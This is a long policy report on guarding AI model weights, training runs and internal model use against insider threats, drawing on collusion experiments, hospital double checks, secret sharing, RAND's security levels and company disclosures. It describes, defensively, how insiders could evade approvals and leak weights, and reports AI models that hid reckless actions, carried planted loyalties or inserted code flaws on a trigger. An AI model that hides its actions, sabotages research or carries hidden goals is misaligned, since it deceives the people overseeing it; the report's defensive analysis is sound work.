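Without chat, the two officials behaved as if they decided independently. Chat hardly changed how willing each one was to accept a bribe, but it made them far more likely to give the same answer. More bribes succeeded as a result, because a bribe needed both officials to accept. They also refused together more often, but this gave no extra protection because one refusal was already enough to block a bribe.

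Players in Horten's game earned only snacks, and the only harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper. The result is still useful because it isolates the effect of a shared influence on two approvers.

Knowing the approvers can also help a briber. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that requiring a second official reduced corruption by making the outcome less certain. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe an official would take. An engineer who knows which colleagues would help has a similar advantage.

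If an AI company records each approver's decision before any discussion, someone else can later ask an approver why they changed a refusal to an approval. Sometimes there will be a good reason, such as the requester supplying a missing detail. The split votes in Schikora's experiment suggest that these reversals deserve more attention than requests that both approvers accepted immediately.

### Pairs who profit by lying together

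Weisel and Shalvi, in *Corrupt Collaboration*, studied pairs who could create their own profit, unlike in a bribery game, where somebody outside the pair offers the money. In each of 20 rounds, one player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw the report, rolled another die in private, and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros; otherwise neither earned anything. The second player was in much the same position as an approver who gains when a request goes through.

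| Who played | Rounds with matching numbers |
|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 16.7% |
| One person reporting both rolls | 54.9% |
| Two people who both gain from a match | 81.5% |
| Two people, the second paid €1 whatever happens | about 41% |

Half of the second players in the main version reported a match in all 20 rounds, which would almost never happen by luck. If the first player reported a six every time, the second always matched it. Paying the second player a fixed amount halved the number of matches but left it at more than twice the honest rate, even though these players were lying only for someone else's benefit. It therefore makes sense to pay approvers the same whether or not they approve, but an approver with nothing to gain may still want to help a colleague.

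The main comparison used 20 pairs and 36 people playing alone. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the paired versions with British participants and got similar results. Doubling the payments made no detectable difference, but the top prize was only £12 a round, so this is little evidence of what people would do for millions.

Other researchers have used the same game, which matters because journals have retracted several studies of dishonesty in recent years after allegations of fabricated data. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined 123 versions of 21 such tasks, with 10,923 participants, and had the original data for nearly all of them. In the versions of the dice game where both players gained equally, the second player reported a match in 52% of rounds on average, about three times the rate expected from honest reports but well below the 81.5% in the original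 experiment.

Partners' behaviour was also closely linked in the combined data. When the first player always reported a six, 68% of second players reported a match every time, compared with 26% otherwise. Lying also increased as the rounds went on. An approver who works with the same requester for years might likewise become more dishonest over time, starting with small favours.

Groups of three lied about as much as pairs. If sharing responsibility among more people made each of them readier to lie, the larger groups should have lied more. This comparison is across different experiments, so it can't rule out such an effect, and it doesn't test Sagan's separate worry about shirking. Groups also didn't lie significantly less when their members gained unequal amounts, which weakens the case that changing an approver's pay would be enough.

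Choosing the right people seems to matter more. Leib and colleagues describe an experiment by Gross and De Dreu that tested whether participants tended to follow rules, then paired them with similar people. On a scale where 0% is honest and 100% is the largest possible gain from lying, pairs of rule followers scored 16% and pairs of rule breakers 41%. This result supports vetting approvers and is another reason not to let requesters choose them.

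### From students to colleagues

These games probably overstate how readily a professional would join a serious crime. Most participants were in laboratories, cheating an experimenter out of small sums. Leib and colleagues found less lying outside the laboratory, and less when the lie hurt other participants or a charity. They also excluded experiments that punished lying. An employee who helps to steal a model risks their career and possibly prison, and the company's log will record their name.

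Other differences make collusion easier in real workplaces than in the laboratory. Strangers in an experiment have 10 or 20 rounds to learn whether a partner will cheat, while colleagues may have years, and can see how a coworker treats small rules before suggesting that they break a big one together.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) studied how this knowledge affects cheating. A plotter needs a partner dishonest enough to join the plot but loyal enough not to betray the plotter. In the experiment, 378 students in Rome played in groups of six. In each round, a player could take a safe payment of 2 units or try to join another player in a dice game. Matching numbers paid both players, as before, but if the second player reported exactly one less than the first, the second player took everything. A first player who falsely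 reported a six could therefore earn 6 units if the partner also reported a six, but would get nothing if the partner reported a five.

Players tried to join a partner in 94% of decisions when they could see what everyone in the group had reported in the previous round, compared with 82% to 84% when they saw only their current partner's last report. Betrayal was also least common when everyone's reports were visible. By chance, players in the groups with more information were more experienced and had reported higher rolls when playing alone, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

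A team that has worked together for a long time resembles the groups with more information, because its members may find it easy to guess who would keep a secret. Andrighetto and colleagues cite an analysis of 750 fraudsters by the accounting firm KPMG, in which those who colluded tended to be more senior and to have been at the company longer than those who acted alone. They caution that such figures may partly reflect who gets caught. Even so, both findings support drawing approvers from outside the requester's usual team and changing them regularly, as NIST suggests.

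None of these games tested people who collude out of conviction. Two engineers might copy a model because they both believe the company is about to misuse it, or help a chief executive because they admire the chief executive's plans. Neither fixed pay nor the fear that a partner might keep all the money would discourage them. No player could dismiss a partner who refused, so the games also can't show how often an approver would refuse a superior.

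### A second nurse checks the drug

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested this in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. They randomly assigned the pairs to use single or double checks in a simulated case with planted errors.

Nurses had two errors to find. One was a wrong dose for the patient's weight, which they could detect only by doing a calculation. The other was the wrong vial, which they could detect by reading the label. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* reports that double checks improved detection of both, but many errors still went undetected. Approval requests contain both kinds of error. An approver might easily notice that a file is going to the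 wrong address, yet miss a harmful setting in a long training configuration.

Evidence from across hospitals is weaker. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double checking and rated three as high quality. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, one of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the procedure. None of the 13 studies measured whether double checking reduced harm to patients. The review therefore leaves the value of double checking uncertain.

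A larger trial covered 1,680 patients in six French emergency departments, where one doctor often manages a patient's care alone. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* reports that adverse events fell by 40% when doctors systematically checked each other's cases. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, point out that most of the reduction was in near misses, meaning errors that could have harmed a patient but didn't. This trial is probably the best evidence in this section that a second person helps in real work, because the doctors were treating actual patients alongside their usual colleagues.

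The second person can also make things worse. PSQH mentions cases in which a less experienced nurse suspected an error and a more experienced colleague talked them out of acting on it. In Schikora's game, the official who objected often gave way to earn more, but these nurses deferred to someone who seemed to know better, and nobody had a bad motive. A junior approver at an AI company could likewise drop a correct objection when a famous researcher explains why the request is safe. The approver needs a way to take the question to a third person without first having to win the argument.

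### Independent checks and primed checks

Two nurses can check a drug together without both of them verifying it. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second the answer, for example by saying, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?" *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* describes an independent check as one in which each nurse separately verifies details such as the drug and the dose. The second nurse works out the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's figure.

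Priming may explain why double checks sometimes achieve so little. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Double checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Most double checks were primed, and these were no better than single checks at reducing the number or seriousness of errors. The researchers didn't assign the checks at random, so nurses may have asked for a second check when a dose was more difficult, which would hide some of the benefit of double checking.

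A second checker can catch far more errors when told specifically what to verify. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a simulation by White and colleagues in which a second nurse used a checklist when a drug was about to be given to the wrong patient. Nurses caught 80% of these errors when the checklist specifically told them to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it didn't.

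At an AI company, an instruction to "review this request" is like the first checklist. A better form would ask the approver to look in the system itself for the copy's destination and the list of people who will have access, then type in both. The company could compare these answers with the requester's. Showing the requester's answers first would prime the approver, who would only have to agree with them.

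Specific instructions help only with dangers that somebody has anticipated. They also work better against mistakes than against deception. The label on a wrong vial is accurate, so a nurse can catch the error by reading it, but a malicious requester can choose a project name and a reason that look right. Approvers would therefore probably catch a smaller share of disguised requests than nurses catch of medication errors, even if they were equally careful.

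### Tired approvers and rare attacks

People who handle many requests may begin to approve them automatically, a problem often called approval fatigue. But in one study in ECRI's table, independent double checks caught 95% of errors, and neither workload nor time on shift affected the rate. Tiredness alone doesn't have to make a check ineffective if the task is clear and people do it properly.

However, an approver of access to model weights would encounter attacks far less often than a nurse encounters drug errors. If an approver handles ten requests each working day and one in 5,000 is malicious, the approver would see about one attack every two years. A nurse in a simulation encounters a planted error within a single session and may well expect one.

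If one in every 200 requests were fake, this approver would see a bad request about once a month. The company could also measure priming by showing the requester's explanation alongside some fakes and, for others, only after the approver has answered.

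## Engineering designs for weights, training runs and internal use

An approval rule is only as strong as whatever stops people from acting without approval. If that is only a written policy, an engineer with the right password can ignore it. A company can do better with software that withholds access until a second person approves the request, then issues a password that works for an hour. But an administrator who can edit the software's records can forge an approval. For stored weights, the company can remove this weakness by encrypting them and splitting the key among several people, so that even an administrator who controls the whole storage system cannot read them.

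### Splitting a key with a straight line

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method of secret sharing in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to rebuild it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x

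The key is the line's height at x = 0. Each person gets the height at a different point: f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. The people with 10 and 13 see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so they go back one step from 10 and get the key, 7. The people with 10 and 16 see a rise of 6 over two steps, which gives the same slope and key. The people with 13 and 16 go back two steps from 13 and also get 7.

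With ordinary arithmetic, one share would reveal something about the key. If the key and the slope were known not to be negative, the person with 10 would know that the key was at most 10. Shamir's method therefore uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Modulo 17, the number after 16 is 0, so a fourth share would be 7 + 12 = 19, which becomes 2. For the person with 10, a key of 0 would now fit a slope of 10, and a key of 12 would fit a slope of 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which wraps around to 10. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about the key.

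Unlike a number below 17, a real key can't feasibly be guessed, because it is usually 256 binary digits long. To require three people, the computer uses a curve that three points determine. More generally, a k-of-n rule uses a curve that k points determine.

Anyone who obtains two shares can rebuild the key alone. The computer that creates the shares also has the key, as does any computer that rebuilds it. A company can use a tamper-resistant device for both jobs, much as ICANN does for the internet's root key. Someone could also submit a false share. If the person with 13 claimed to have 14, the calculation would give a slope of 4 and a key of 6. The wrong key wouldn't open the file, so the false share would only block access. A third person's share would show that something was wrong.

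### Weights are a file in constant use

A permissive action link suits a nuclear weapon because the weapon stays locked for almost its whole life, but a model is useful only while it is running. Staff and customers send it requests every hour, so decrypted weights stay in the memory of many chips, and two people could not approve every answer. Once the decryption key is released, the people and programs with access to those chips may be able to copy or misuse the weights.

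Copying a model is also much easier than stealing a bomb. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider at an AI company could take years of research "in minutes". Unlike a stolen bomb, the model wouldn't be missing afterwards.

Some differences favour the company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that the most capable models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Software can record every operation on the weights. A chip that detects tampering can erase its keys with little loss because the company has other copies of the weights, whereas a weapon that disables itself is lost. A stolen model also becomes outdated as better ones appear, while a stolen bomb stays dangerous for a long time.

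For weights in use, then, approval has to cover the code that runs on them and the data that leaves.

### Controlling the code

A company can set its chips to run only signed code. After reviewers approve a program, the company uses a signing key to create a digital signature for it. If anyone later changes a single character, the signature no longer matches and the chip won't run the program. Whoever has the signing key can authorize any code, so the company should split that key as well.

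Attestation lets a chip prove to another computer what it is running. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it is loading.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key.
4. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match, it sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only that chip can read it.

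With this design, approvers authorize one program on certain chips instead of handing a key to an engineer. The chip decrypts the weights inside an enclave, an area that the rest of the computer can't read, and no person ever sees the key.

Approved code can still leak model weights. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single number from the weights. It looks harmless, but someone who ran it enough times could copy the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, in which someone combines operations that are each permitted. Their SL5 Standard notes that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. Their suggested remedies include having the chip check that operations run in an approved order and bundling operations into larger, verified units.

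The chips have other gaps. According to the standard, the enclaves on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor, and vendors don't claim that commercial designs resist physical attacks. Some insiders have physical access to the machines, so they could attempt such attacks.

### Limiting what leaves

A cap on outgoing data limits the damage if approved code leaks. RAND describes a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. But RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could keep just 4 bits of each number in the model, and that even a quarter of a model might have dangerous abilities. If the original used 16 bits per number, the thief would need only 62.5 gigabytes, which would take about 18 years to copy.

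A cap on how much each person can send out is weak against collusion. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each send out a gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. If all 50 worked together, they could take the smaller version in under six weeks. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total sent out by everyone. RAND's example is 1% of the size of the weights per year, and at that rate the same theft would take more than six years.

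Heavy internal use makes a low cap impractical. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents produced text at an invented but plausible 200 bytes a second, a connection that could carry all of it could also carry a terabyte in about two days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the protected area and sending out only its results. Even if this cut the traffic by 99%, a connection sized for the remainder could carry out the 62.5-gigabyte version in 12 days.

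Some experts RAND interviewed thought these caps were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both views may be right about different systems. A cap suits a server that stores weights or supports a few researchers, but a system that serves thousands of agents has to rely more on controlling the code.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. The second level still doesn't try to stop insiders. The higher ones do, and each includes the measures below it:

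| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the rules it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy; at least two approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Changes to the code that gives access to weights wait at least 24 hours; no one person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval |
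| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; nobody can recover a lost key |

SL3 also limits how many people have each kind of access. At most 20 can copy the weights, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 can run their own code on them under an output cap. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

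The rule against pairs at SL4 is stricter than a two-person rule, because two colluding employees would still need a third person. The 24-hour wait also helps against collusion, since it gives colleagues who weren't asked to approve the change a chance to see it and object. RAND designed the wait partly for an attacker who takes over several employees' computers and tries to propose and approve a change overnight.

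Few of the measures restrain a company's leaders. One exception, at SL4, is that employees should know how to contact an outside body, such as the FBI, about suspicious access that involves a senior official. RAND's report covers only the theft and copying of weights, so a company could follow all of it and still let one person tamper with a training run or misuse a model through an approved interface.

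### The SL5 Standard

RAND wrote in a 2024 report that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Nevo, the report's lead author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing data centre could both make full use of the most capable models and defend them against the most capable states.

The SL5 Standard is meant to close that gap. A nonprofit task force published version 0.1 in March 2026 and wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. That may be too late for the standard's main purpose, protecting companies that are close to automating AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, such automation will probably arrive before companies reach SL5.

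The standard would keep weights in "Weight Enclaves". These are whole isolated networks, each in a single building, inside physically protected areas called Red Zones. Four of its rules bear on approval:

- Two people, including at least one specially vetted custodian, must authorize critical operations on the weights.
- Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone who isn't a custodian needs an escort.
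- Nobody may write and run code interactively beside the weights. All code has to pass testing and receive a signature first.
- Hardware caps the data leaving an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

The ban on interactive coding makes the other rules more effective because it gives reviewers a finished program to read. A second person watching an engineer's screen would struggle to judge the hundreds of commands the engineer can run in an afternoon. The ban especially hinders researchers who study a model's internals, because they often don't know what to look for until they have seen the previous result. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and this kind of research needs full access to the weights.

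The draft has clear gaps as a safeguard against insiders. It is designed mainly to defend against states, and it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Each company decides which operations need two people. The rule doesn't require the second person to be independent of the requester's superiors, so a chief executive who could appoint and dismiss the custodians could comply with it and still control both approvals. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager also certifies that its buildings meet the standard, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question, along with whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

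### Copying the weights

Suppose an engineer wants to copy a new model to a second data centre. The approvers need to see which version will be copied, which machines will receive it, who will have access there, how many copies the engineer wants and when the company will delete them. The system should take these details from the transfer job, not from the engineer's description.

If a custodian and an approver from another part of the company agree, the system encrypts the copy and sends it. The key server releases the key only after verifying that the receiving chips are running approved software. A courier who duplicated the disk on the way could not decrypt the file. Afterwards, somebody who took no part in the request should check that the number of copies matches the record.

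An engineer could try to avoid this process by moving the model in pieces, each labelled as test data, so the system should count everything that leaves against one total for that model. After the transfer, a manager at the new site could also add 40 names to the list of people the approvers agreed to. The approval should lapse whenever that list grows, until the approvers have seen the new names.

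The known leaks show why it matters who receives a model. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe how the French company Mistral shared a model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024. Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public forum a week after Meta announced a gradual release to researchers and partners. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing weights as of December 2025. Volkov and colleagues suggest that outside testers could work in a secure room, with full access to a model but no way to carry it out.

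### Starting a large training run

When the engineer next wants to train the model further, the approvers should see a manifest, a file that lists the starting weights, the data, the training code, the settings, each planned stage and the amount of computing. The manifest should identify the weights, data and code by their fingerprints. If the computers will run only what is in the approved manifest, nobody can get approval for one run and start another.

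An approver can see the list without understanding the data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment where researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. No approver can read billions of documents, but an approver can look at what has changed since the last approved dataset, read a random sample, and ask a specialist to search the rest with automated tools.

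A separate security guide from RAND recommends that only staff in authorized roles be able to start or change training. That reduces the number of people who could tamper with a run, but each of them could still do it alone.

People can evade a rule that applies only to large runs by splitting them into smaller ones. If runs above 100 units of computing need approval, a researcher could do six runs of 90 units, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and use 540 units without approval. The rule should instead count all the computing since the last approved version, so that the second run would need approval.

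This still misses a small run that plants a secret loyalty in a model. Since approvers can't review every small run, it may be better to add a check when a model leaves the experiment. Researchers could fine-tune freely in an isolated area, but approvers would have to review every run in a model's history before anyone could release it to colleagues or customers, or use it to train a successor. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends signing and recording weights and training data so that a platform can verify exactly which version it is running. With such records, the company's systems could reject a model with an unapproved run in its history. A researcher could still misuse an experimental model inside the isolated area, so the area needs monitoring and a cap on outgoing data.

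Large runs also change after they start, because chips fail, engineers restart from a saved copy, and someone may want to replace bad data. If the initial approval covers every later change, an insider can wait until the run is approved and then add a stage. Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces a NIST control that calls for dual authorization of changes to the parts of a system that an organization chooses. For a training run, the manifest could allow routine changes in advance, such as a restart from the last saved copy. New data, a new objective or an extra stage would go back to the approvers.

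It's hard to check afterwards that a run followed its manifest. *AI Integrity* (2026) explains that the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. The paper calls for storing a snapshot at every step, which could be very expensive. A hypothetical run with 100,000 steps and one terabyte per snapshot would need 100,000 terabytes of storage.

An approach that needs less compute would be to keep 1,000 snapshots and rerun a random tenth of the stretches between them. If an insider had tampered with 50 stretches, the chance of rerunning at least one of them would be over 99%. If the insider had tampered with only one, the chance would be 10%. The method also requires a rerun to produce exactly the same weights, which is difficult when thousands of chips share the work, and *AI Integrity* calls for more research on this problem. Even a perfect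 rerun would catch only departures from the manifest, so it would not reveal harmful examples that the approvers had missed in the approved data.

### Giving a team an unrestricted model

Finally, the engineer's team asks to use the new model without its safety filters. No weights move and no training takes place, so a company might not treat this as sensitive. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes that a typical frontier AI company requires several people's approval only for access to its most sensitive assets. Yet insiders don't need a copy of the weights to misuse a model, and Delaney and colleagues warn that they could use advanced internal models to develop biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

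The approvers should see which limits the team wants to remove, who will use the model, for what task and for how long. They also need to know what the model will have access to, because an unfiltered model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than one with internet access and thousands of chips. The system can then give each named person temporary access to only the approved version and tools. If the task is to test the model's knowledge of viruses, the approvers can refuse internet access and keep the hacking filters on.

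Nobody can tell from a request how the team will use the model. A team with permission to test virology questions could start looking for flaws in a rival's software the next day, so the second person's work has to continue after approval. Someone outside the team should read a sample of what its members ask the model and compare it with the stated task. RAND's SL3 has a related rule that nobody should have a separate, unmonitored way to use a sufficiently capable model. An approver can reasonably agree to remove a model's filters, but a request to remove the logs as well should be much harder to grant.

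Teams can split these requests too. Five people might each ask for a fifth of the computing that a cyberattack needs, or one team might renew a two-week approval for a year. Approvers should see all related requests together, with the total time and computing so far. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an online essay on hidden loyalties, recommends logs that nobody can alter, which would also stop a team from hiding its earlier requests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends applying strict access rules to executives as well, but only in the context of systems that train models. The same rule makes sense for these requests, because an executive can easily claim that a confidential project needs a model without limits.

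### Emergency overrides

One person should be able to stop a model in an emergency, because stopping a run, cutting off a user or disconnecting a data centre rarely helps anyone steal or misuse the model. Someone might stop a run out of spite, but the company can restart it. The restart should need no new approval if nothing has changed, because staff would hesitate to stop a model if every false alarm led to a week of paperwork.

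Many other emergencies need no override if the company prepares for them. If a data centre might fail, approvers can agree to a standby copy in advance. If people might lose their shares of a key, the company can create more shares. RAND's SL5 rules out any other way to recover a key, which is sensible because a master key in an executive's safe would let one person bypass all the approvers. This leaves a small risk of losing the model permanently. If each person has a 5% chance of losing their share, a 2-of-3 rule has a 0.7% chance of losing the key, calculated in the same way as for approvers who can't be reached.

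Urgent repairs are harder because, under SL4, a repair to the code that gives access to the weights has to wait 24 hours, even if hackers are already exploiting the flaw. An override would let an engineer change that code at once, which is what a malicious insider would want. The company could instead shut down the access until the 24 hours are over. RAND's SL5 makes the same choice, putting the security of the weights above keeping the system running. The shutdown would lose the company a day's work or revenue, so its managers will be tempted to use the override.

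Occasionally, someone may need more access quickly, for example to use an unreleased model to help defend a hospital's computers during an attack. This is the most dangerous override, because a chief executive could declare an emergency to get the same access for other purposes. It should still require approval from two people, drawn from a group on duty around the clock. The access should end within hours, and nobody should be able to use an override to change the list of approvers or switch off the logs.

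If only one approver can be reached, the company could borrow an idea from the Minuteman missiles, where a single launch centre can act alone, but only after a delay of several hours. One approver's consent would start a countdown, and the system would immediately notify all the other approvers and someone outside the company's management. Any of them could cancel the request before the countdown ended.

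## What AI companies disclose about approvals and insider access

Companies could already build many of these safeguards, but outsiders know which ones are in use only from what the companies choose to publish. The table groups five companies' published practices by the action each practice controls. "In force" means a company says it follows the practice. "Planned" covers goals with a target date, as well as steps a company intends to take once a model crosses a risk threshold. "Recommended" means a company thinks developers should adopt the practice but hasn't promised to do so unilaterally.

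| Company | Access to weights | Training runs | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In force: a second employee approves access | In force: people review most of the code. Planned: central records by January 2027. Unstated: a second approver for each run | In force: one officer approves relevant deployments. Recommended: limits that bind even the chief executive |
| OpenAI | In force: more than one person approves access to stored research weights | Unstated | In force: the chief executive or a delegate decides, after advice from a safety group |
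| Google DeepMind | Recommended: security levels based on RAND's | Unstated | Planned: a safety review before large-scale internal use of models that can greatly speed up AI research |
| Meta | Planned: only a small group can reach a model that crosses a risk threshold | Unstated | Planned: the same restriction |
| xAI | In force: security meant to stop thieves who don't work for a state. Unstated: a second approver | Unstated | Unstated |

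Anthropic's row is current as of October 2026. The other rows are based on documents from 2024 and 2025, so those companies may do more by now.

OpenAI's rule for weights is the closest to Anthropic's. In June 2024, the company wrote that access to storage holding research weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access the weights on their own. That restriction did not apply to the team itself, whose members would find it easiest to copy a model. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so an approval rule could have protected them only until release.

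None of the five companies describes a rule requiring a second person to approve each training run, although training is when someone would give a model a secret loyalty. Their deployment rules mostly determine who advises the company's leaders. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the process, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

### Anthropic's second approver for the weights

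Anthropic has published the most about its controls and their gaps. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule, much like the one the company proposed in 2023, that requires a second person to approve temporary access. Software enforces the rule, which also requires the requester to log in with a physical security key and the second person to approve "at the time of the request". This timing should stop colleagues from approving each other's work in advance.

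Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) adds that the rule covers "other sensitive resources", without listing them. Neither document explains who may approve, whether the requester picks the approver, whether the two share a manager, or how often approvers refuse, although these details largely determine how much protection the rule gives.

Some of the answers may be in text that Anthropic has withheld. In February, Anthropic redacted part of its description of the two-person rule for public safety reasons. It redacted part of the same description in an April assessment of Mythos Preview to protect intellectual property. The August Risk Report lists ten controls on weights and redacts caveats to six of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis. Anthropic doesn't say which six, but the earlier redactions suggest that the two-person rule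 may be among them. In May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls but didn't say which controls they affected.

The February report contains evidence on how carefully people approve requests, though in a different setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually asks for its user's approval before running a command the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. The likely reason, it wrote, is that almost no commands are malicious, so people stop being careful. Someone approving access to weights probably sees fewer requests and takes each one more seriously, but malicious requests are presumably very rare there too.

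### The insiders outside the standard

On May 14, 2025, about a week before it activated these protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers they had to stop. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

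Anyone who can make a request under the two-person rule is therefore a sophisticated insider. The standard doesn't require Anthropic's protections to stop sophisticated insiders, even though they are the people whose requests an approver would judge. It does require protection against "basic" insiders, such as a salesperson with no access who steals a researcher's login.

Anthropic says the rule makes an attacker who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. The rule may also stop a lone researcher, who needs a colleague's approval like everyone else, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would.

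The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, explains the exclusion. Anthropic was concerned about biological and chemical dangers from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, a way of writing requests that reliably defeats a model's filters, more likely to cause this than theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic thought they added little to the overall risk. Its other concern was AI systems sabotaging research from inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

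The argument about numbers is incomplete because one thief can give a model to everyone. After an employee of a Mistral partner leaked a Mistral model in 2024, nobody needed a jailbreak to use it without restrictions. The reasons also do not cover the danger of a small group using a model to seize power or attack a private target. Such a group needs only one copy and has no reason to share it.

Critics objected to the number of people the exclusion might cover. Cloud companies run machines that process Anthropic's weights, and some of their staff can access those machines. One critic estimated that hundreds of people, many of them outside Anthropic, therefore had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. The reply was that hardly anyone at these partners has authorized access to weights. The critics' reading fits the wording better, because the definition refers to access to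 systems that process weights, not permission to use the weights. However, Anthropic also requires its partners to have their own protections against insiders.

In 2025, Anthropic justified the exclusion by arguing that its models didn't warrant the protection. By February 2026, it was instead saying that stopping these insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The newer reason is more worrying because it would still apply if the models did warrant the protection. Anthropic kept the exclusion in the August report and added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

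### Training runs

For training, Anthropic relies heavily on code review. By April 2026, people reviewed the large majority of the significant code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for mismatches between their stated purpose and what they do. Neither check would reveal harmful examples that someone had planted in the training data.

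One of Anthropic's tests shows why the training data matters. Researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. According to Anthropic's April assessment, the company's audit of the finished model missed this behaviour, but its tools for monitoring training flagged the data that had produced it, and its monitoring of models in use caught the flaws. Lamerton and Roger's experiment with secret loyalties also suggests that the data matters.

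In 2026, Anthropic also checked a sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves. It was looking for conflicts with Claude's constitution, its public statement of how its models should act. In October, it reported that the check had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it no longer runs the check routinely. That is a good reason to drop a search for ordinary mistakes, but a weaker one if the search might also catch sabotage, because attacks should be so rare that even a useful check could find nothing for years. Anthropic could learn more by planting harmful examples in the data and seeing which reviews find them.

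Its main plan here is to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027. AI systems would search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The records would let someone compare what happened with what the approvers had agreed to, though they couldn't stop a training run. They will be reliable only if the people they cover can't edit them.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It could detect an altered copy swapped in for the approved model, but not a loyalty trained into the approved model itself.

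### Who approves internal use

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees its scaling policy, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Under a former safety goal, this officer could require a finished audit of an important new model's behaviour before the model went into internal use. The officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use first, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former safety targets. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable time. The same officer gave both approvals, so the arrangement did not require a second person. Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026 while it reconsidered its alignment targets.

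There is a good argument for early use, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic therefore treats real work by its own staff as some of its best evidence. But early use is also risky. According to the April assessment, staff were already making extensive use of early versions of Mythos Preview that took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done. A second approver could allow early use by a small, closely monitored group and refuse to widen it until the audit was complete.

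The officer isn't clearly independent of the chief executive. The two jointly give final approval to each Risk Report and decide whether its assessment justifies the company's plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint directors. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.
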